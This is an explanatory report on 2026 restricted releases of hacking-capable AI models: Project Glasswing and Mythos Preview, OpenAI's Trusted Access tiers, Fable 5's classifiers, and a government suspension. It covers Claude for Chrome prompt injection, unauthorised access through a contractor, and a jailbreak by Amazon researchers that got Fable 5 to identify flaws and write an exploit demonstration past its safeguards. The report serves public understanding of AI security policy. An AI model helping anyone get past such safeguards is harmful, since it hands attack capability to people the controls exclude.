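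Other people's messages could also reach Anthropic without any attack. Under the UK terms in force when the preview began, Anthropic would not train its models on users' private material unless they gave feedback on it or the company's safety systems flagged it. The terms that took effect on 8 October 2025 allow training unless the user opts out. Screenshots become part of the conversation, so the training data could include an email from someone who has never used Claude and has no way to opt out.

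### What a volunteer could recover

Anthropic's terms offered little to a participant who lost money. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for US users took effect on 8 October, six weeks into the preview. Under these terms, use of the service is "solely at your own risk", and Anthropic's total liability is limited to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A subscriber who had paid $100 a month for six months could therefore recover at most $600, even if they lost more because Claude sent their business plans to a stranger.

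British consumers had somewhat better protection. Under the UK terms from the same date, Anthropic accepted responsibility for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of contract, up to six months' fees or £100. The limit did not apply to death or injury caused by negligence, and consumers kept their statutory rights. Anthropic would have struggled to argue that a prompt injection was unforeseeable, because it had published an 11.2% success rate for such attacks. But a volunteer would still have had to show that the company had been negligent or had broken the contract, and Anthropic could have pointed to its warnings and safeguards.

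The UK terms also forbid business use and exclude liability for lost profits. A British volunteer who let Claude handle an expense report, another use in Anthropic's announcement, may have broken the contract. Anthropic's terms under Irish law are similar, with a liability cap of at least €100.

These conditions are common in the industry. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and found that all of them disclaim any guarantee of quality and make users solely responsible for what the system produces. Birhane also notes that people generally don't understand such terms well, even though they are legally binding. A volunteer may have read every safety warning in the preview without realising how little compensation they could claim.

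Anthropic also makes users responsible for all of Claude's "Actions", including messages it sends and purchases it makes. The contract defines Actions as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, based on the user's input. A volunteer could argue that an action ordered by a hidden message doesn't fit that definition. How far courts would enforce such terms depends on general law.

The accountant's clients have no contract with Anthropic, so the $100 limit doesn't bind them. But if a client sued Anthropic over the stolen records, the US terms would let Anthropic ask the accountant to pay the claim and Anthropic's legal fees.

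## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for software defenders

Anthropic chose the participants for Claude Mythos Preview, whereas volunteers signed up for the Claude for Chrome preview. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It let about 50 organisations use the model through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give them a head start on attackers.

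### What the model can do

A vulnerability does no damage until someone writes an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something like steal data or take over a computer. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 could find flaws but rarely exploit them. It tried several hundred times to write exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic. Willison says that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thinks the caution is justified in this case.

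The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a large improvement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, software that billions of devices use to secure their connections. It wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine to visitors. The maintainers of wolfSSL have since patched the flaw, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May.

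Anthropic wrote in the same update that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Filters work poorly here because defenders and attackers both start by asking the model to find flaws in a program. Anthropic limited access to selected users as a substitute for safeguards that did not yet exist.

### Who got it, and on what terms

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and staging attacks on their own systems.

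Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they never held its files. Anthropic charged $25 per million *tokens* (fragments of text about the length of a short word) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover these charges, or up to $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 organisations. It also donated $4 million to open-source groups. Notebookcheck reports that $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

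On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It made the decision itself, after several weeks of working with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, but the company did not specify them in the announcement.

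Anthropic did not name the new organisations either. They included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times story that 9to5Mac (2026) cites. The expansion came one day after Anthropic announced its plan to list on the stock market, so the company had another reason to want good news about its model.

Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations depend on, so their patches also help people outside the programme.

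### From candidate to patch

Glasswing partners searched mostly their own code, and by 22 May they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. It has published detailed figures only for the open-source work, on a dashboard it updates periodically (Anthropic, 2026).

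The model first produces a candidate, meaning a crash or a suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges whether it is real and how serious, and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a patch. Users are protected only once they install the patch, and Anthropic does not track installation.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
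|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list message by Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), preserves the May totals for reports and patches. Subtracting the direct reports from the total number of reports leaves 467 reviewed reports.

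By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and judged 6,009 of them valid. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported flaws had been through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

That leaves more than 4,000 findings that a firm had confirmed but that no maintainer had received as a reviewed report. Some were duplicates or flaws that somebody else had already reported. Others were new, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report them. It therefore knew of real weaknesses in software whose owners hadn't heard about them.

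Direct reporting is faster, but the maintainer has to check the findings. By November, the firms had rejected 5.8% of the findings they reviewed. As of May, they had rejected 9.4% of the more serious ones. If the direct reports were wrong about as often, between 190 and 300 of them were false alarms. Mythos Preview also overestimates severity. It rated 1,752 findings high or critical, and reviewers agreed with only 62% of those ratings.

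### Why most flaws stayed unpatched

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Responsible disclosure usually keeps a flaw confidential for 90 days, and the programme was still early in that period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting. The programme was also sending reports to maintainers who already had too many to handle.

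The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, because by 2 November more than five months had passed since the count of 1,596. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, they would cover only 39% of it. The true share could be higher if some of the early reports were duplicates, or lower if many of the patches were for later reports.

Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Its other figures show that maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws, so the average probably covers only the flaws already fixed and leaves out the slower ones.

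Between May and November, maintainers released about three patches a day for these flaws, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports outstanding in November, even if no more arrived. The time would be shorter if they had also fixed some flaws without announcing it.

Maintainers were under pressure before Glasswing began. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, described months of AI-written reports that were obviously wrong, then a sudden change to good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours every day on them. Correct reports create more work because maintainers can't just discard them as they can false ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

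If it takes two hours to read a report and reproduce the flaw, 5,087 reports would take more than 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work, before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much to credits for using its own model as it donated to open-source groups, although it said the shortage was of people to check and repair the flaws. In June it said it would shift its support towards reporting and fixing flaws, and that it was discussing with others how to do so on a large scale.

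The model can also write patches, and many partners use it for this. But a careless patch can break every program that relies on the code, so maintainers still have to understand a patch before they accept it.

### Companies that fixed their own code

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the world's web traffic, used the model to find 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

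A company that searches its own code can skip most of the steps that slow down open-source work, such as finding the right person, persuading them that the report is genuine and agreeing on a publication date. The people who receive the finding are usually paid to deal with it. Firefox is also open source, so the advantage seems to come from paid staff and a regular release schedule, not from keeping the code secret.

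The clearest evidence comes from a different product, Claude Security, which scans large companies' code and suggests repairs. In three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic sold to the public.

Anthropic did not say how serious those 2,100 flaws were, and an easy flaw in a company's internal tool may matter much less than one in wolfSSL. Still, the result weakens the case that defenders mainly lacked a more powerful model, because many apparently had plenty to fix with the model they could already buy.

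### What outsiders can check

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the May figures. He thought it odd that the model had found so many vulnerabilities and that almost none had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it instead of releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

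Anthropic's reason for secrecy is sound but limited. A detailed description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers find it, and even after a patch comes out, users remain exposed until they install it. The company says it will publish much more once users have widely installed the patches.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding, a short code calculated from the text of the report. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but changing even one letter would produce a different hash. When the confidential period ends and Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written exactly that report when it said it had. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure.

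This proves when Anthropic wrote a report, but not that the flaw is real or that the totals are right. In November, three of the totals, including the number of reported flaws, were lower than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many reports described the same flaw twice. Anthropic corrected the figures openly, but the need for a correction shows that Schneier had reason to be suspicious of them.

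Schneier's doubts about the model itself have held up less well. The dashboard lists dozens of published flaws in well-known software, including Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSSL and LibreOffice. Willison looked up a flaw that Anthropic had described in the OpenBSD operating system and found a recent fix surrounded by 27-year-old code. Mythos Preview also did better than other models at carrying out simulated attacks in tests run by AISI, not Anthropic. Those tests don't directly compare how many flaws each model finds in real code, so Schneier could still be right on that point.

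His complaint is strongest for the partners' 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. These don't appear on the dashboard, and no outside firm is known to have checked them. Apart from examples such as Mozilla's, Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed, though it could have published that number without helping attackers.

### Access through a contractor

Anthropic's control over who used the model failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April and had used the model regularly for the two weeks since.

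*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune's summary of the Bloomberg story, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's careful vetting of its partners did not keep intruders out, because they seem to have gained access through one of its own suppliers. Anthropic could still cut off their access, since they did not have the model's files, but if Bloomberg's account is right, it had not done so after two weeks.

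David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was close to inevitable. Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. With four times as many people, roughly in line with the growth from 50 organisations to 200, it is 86%. Giving more defenders access makes the head start more useful but also raises the chance of a leak.

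Lindner went further and told Fortune that China must already have the model. The only evidence he offered was that a random online group had managed to get it.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, which is 8 to 14 months after Glasswing began.

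OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview from the start. AISI runs a simulated attack called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. A human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to separate the two models clearly. If they were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. However, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's second simulation.

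OpenAI controls access to GPT-5.5, so a rival model like it doesn't by itself end defenders' head start. Attackers gain much more from open-weight models, which they can download and strip of their safeguards.

Open-weight models were a few months behind leading closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on simulated attacks. The lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

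GLM-5.2 did better in private tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found it about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. An open-weight model may well match leading models at finding flaws before it can carry out a long attack.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually sharp improvements that open-weight models might take longer to match.

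In July, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to publish the model's files by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most dangerous result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

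In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the files for two weeks while it worked on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Opinions differ on whether GLM-5.3 ended defenders' head start. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that it has reached the level of Mythos "by all measures". Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to place it level with the best controlled models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's comparison deserves more weight because it rests on a stated measure.

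| Who had a comparable ability | When | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview itself | 7 April | None |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.5 (3 of 10 attacks) | By May | Weeks |
| Anyone, with Kimi K3 (1 of 10 attacks) | Late July, as planned | Under 4 months |
| Anyone, if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3 | Late August, as planned | Under 5 months |
| Anyone, at Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months | October to November | 6 to 7 months |
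| Many companies, on Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

A reasonable estimate is that the first organisations to get access had a head start of five to seven months over people using open-weight models. Those that joined in June had two months less. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, so it may still prove accurate, but an attacker needs only one open-weight model.

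After five to seven months, maintainers had released patches for only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. A different model won't necessarily find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but the duplicates in Anthropic's figures show that its models kept rediscovering flaws they had already found. This suggests that another model of similar ability would find many of the same flaws.

The best models had also improved by then. AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two later OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with much stronger protection in every run they completed. The faster one typically took 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched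 off the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, organisations that had spent the summer preparing for attackers with Mythos Preview now had to prepare for attackers with more capable models.

### Organisations without access

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for defence. It had given early access to about 200, which is about one in a thousand even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000.

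All 11 named launch partners are based in the United States, and only one, JPMorganChase, is a bank. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were not well represented in the first group. In June it added organisations from these industries, but chose those whose failure could affect the most people. A district hospital would not meet that standard, though a large supplier of hospital software might.

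Some benefits of the programme still reach that hospital through patches from its software supplier. But its staff must test each update and schedule downtime to install it, and they now have more updates to handle. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release that spring. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so an organisation that installs it months late may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

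Other benefits reached only the partners. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This did not protect customers of other banks, and the same criminals might well have targeted one of those banks next.

Lindner expected smaller companies to suffer disproportionately from AI-assisted attacks because they would struggle to keep up. This is one security chief's opinion, and little public evidence yet shows how banks or hospitals outside the programme fared compared with those inside. Access also varied between governments. The UK's institute could test Mythos Preview itself, but a financial regulator in a country without such access had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to share.

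Anthropic offered substitutes. Its enterprise customers could use Claude Security, security professionals could apply to use its public models with fewer restrictions, and qualifying customers could ask for the tools that partners had developed. These probably helped organisations with a security team more than those with nobody to run the tools. The strongest versions remained restricted. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, it kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

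### Attacks since April

Reported hacks appear to have risen in the autumn of 2026, according to Lambert. He also describes a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that people began to talk about "Black October". He warns that cryptocurrency companies have always suffered a lot of theft, so they are a poor guide to what AI has changed.

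The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of harm. Glasswing was supposed to increase that number, because defenders disclose the flaws they find and fix. A month with record disclosures could therefore mean that either attackers or defenders did unusually well. Reported attacks measure harm more directly, but they include only those that victims notice and report, and Lambert's examples don't show how many involved AI.

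A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's files in April. When he made that argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he could see little change. At the end of October he largely stood by his view, though nervously, and said he was not a cybersecurity expert. He expected AI to speed up attacks that were already happening, not to cause a sudden collapse.

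His argument assumes that September was a fair test of what would have happened in April. On Barry's figures, GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview, and it arrived after defenders had been patching for almost five months. What happened in September is therefore what one would expect if the head start worked. Attackers also need time to learn how to commit crimes successfully with a new model. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to attract visitors to the site.

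Anthropic's hashes could eventually help settle the matter. As the confidential periods end, researchers will be able to check when Anthropic recorded and reported the flaws that criminals exploited in late 2026. If many of those flaws had been reported to maintainers by the summer but were still unpatched when criminals exploited them, more help for maintainers would have prevented more harm than a longer head start.

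## Vetted customers and government approval: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and had approved about 200 two months after launch. OpenAI wanted thousands of defenders to have such tools, so it let people apply, checked who they were and then relaxed the model's refusals for them. During 2026 both companies turned their restricted releases into standing programmes. The US government forced one new model offline and decided which customers could try another.

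### Checking who is asking

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. The company therefore decided to consider who makes a request as well as its content.

Users proved their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). In return, the model refused fewer of their security questions. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. Verified users still had to obey rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity.

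An identity check deters people who don't want to give their name, and it lets OpenAI ban a person rather than just an account. It doesn't show what someone intends, so a criminal with a valid passport can pass it. A criminal can also get around it by taking over a verified user's account.

OpenAI tightened its login rules to deal with stolen accounts. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on phishing protection, while organisations could confirm that their login systems already had it. From 1 September, individual members needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone without one went back to ordinary access. A passkey makes a login much harder to steal, but it would not stop someone like the contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview leak, who may have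 had his own working login.

Monitoring may also require defenders to share sensitive data. Some business customers use *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI warned that it might not offer its most permissive models on those terms, because it could not see how customers used them. A bank that tests its own network with these models may therefore have to let OpenAI store a record of the network's weaknesses.

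### Three levels of GPT-5.5

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of its new higher tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. It could also analyse programs without their source code, which helps defenders check suspicious software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

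OpenAI began with a limited group of security companies, other organisations and researchers. Participants in the wider programme included US Bank and the security company Zscaler. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AISI to evaluate.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the responses given at each level to questions about a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites.

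| Access | Who gets it | Response in OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses to write an exploit, but offers a tool that checks for the flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Writes an exploit and a practice server to try it on, but won't attack a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Builds an attack for a live system and tries it on a test server |

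OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to accept more requests, and it was not meaningfully better at hacking than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5, which everyone could use, therefore already had the ability, and only safeguards kept ordinary users from it. Someone who tricks the public model into ignoring its safeguards (a *jailbreak*) may get much of what OpenAI reserves for vetted customers.

The highest level also carries the most risk for third parties. Security firms attack live systems at the owner's request to find weaknesses, but the model can't always distinguish this work from an attack without permission. OpenAI relied on vetting, monitoring and limits on approved uses to tell them apart. If those safeguards fail, someone could use the model to attack a company outside the programme.

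### One model, two products

Anthropic took a similar approach on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Nine weeks earlier, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out, Anthropic had considered such a model too dangerous to release publicly with any existing safeguards.

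Fable's classifiers screen requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. When they flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In its tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because the classifiers kept passing the work to Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 40% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 78% for Mythos 5.

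To get this protection, Anthropic blocked many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful requests usually score above 80. A developer that blocks everything above 80 will miss some harmful requests that score slightly lower. If it blocks everything above 50, it catches most of those too, and a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score by 20 points will usually fail. But it also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

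Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to cause harm with biological or chemical weapons. It therefore blocked many biology questions, a range that the commentator Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called "sometimes comically" broad.

### The June order

The US government began setting up its own review a week before Fable 5 came out. President Trump was expected to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

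The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days come before this restricted release, not before public release as news reports described, so the public could wait considerably longer.

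The order expressly rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but noted how extensive a process it creates for reviewing models before release. The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. Project Glasswing had mostly left out organisations of this kind.

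### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The framework was due by 1 August. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export control, a much older power, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed online.

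According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

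Officials had an understandable security reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter, and researchers had got something past the filter within days. Officials could not immediately know how much more would get through. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and basically told officials he had created a "cyber weapon".

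The evidence that later came out was much weaker than that fear implied. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Claude model, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

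Stamos is probably right about this jailbreak. Asking for a pause may still have been reasonable, because a serious jailbreak might look similar on the first day. But a ban based on nationality was a poor way to get one, since it would have left an American criminal with access while taking it away from a hospital in Germany. In practice everyone lost access, including people using Fable 5 for work unrelated to security.

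The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back five days before Fable 5, but for far fewer people. Glasswing partners abroad waited longer, and on 9 July Quartz (2026) reported that only a small set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.

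Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. The safety benefit is hard to see, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed that the industry score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. With a shared scale, millions of people might not lose access to a model over a minor finding, but developers are drafting it themselves, and they lose money when a jailbreak is rated severe.

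### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was ready while Fable 5 was offline. OpenAI showed it to the government, which asked for a limited release first. About 20 customers got access on 26 June. Officials approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. Sol found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack by itself. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

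OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest route to a wide release, but it didn't want this kind of government access process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, companies, defenders and foreign partners.

CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. OpenAI then released the model publicly on 9 July, after 13 days.

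One purpose of the preview was to let vetted customers tell OpenAI how often its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI used outside experts and automated attacks to learn how criminals might get round those safeguards. The automated attacks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

The two cases suggest that reviewing a model before release does less damage than recalling it afterwards. People who waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol could keep using the tools they already had. Anthropic's customers may have moved their work to Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost access to the model on the Friday.

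Neither decision followed published criteria, and officials had other dealings with both companies. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing whether the government might take a stake in the company. Anthropic was suing the government after the Pentagon called it a national security risk and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome of the standoff a "fragile truce". These dealings don't prove that officials favoured either company, but outsiders can't check without published criteria, so Anthropic had reason to ask for a transparent process set out in law.

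### GPT-6 Astra and who gets to defend themselves

GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level for hacking, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days.

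The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Most customers therefore had to wait only days for the model, but much longer for its strongest hacking functions.

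OpenAI had taken a different position in the spring. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and, eventually, automated checks. Three weeks later it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure. In June the government approved its customer list, and in September OpenAI itself limited Astra's full functions to a few testers.

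OpenAI's April post had allowed for this, since it also said that more permissive models need tighter control. Ordinary verified defenders did get a more helpful GPT-5.5, but OpenAI staff still decide who gets the most powerful tools. A passport can show that an applicant is a real person, but no automated check yet shows whether that person can be trusted with a model that breaks into live systems.

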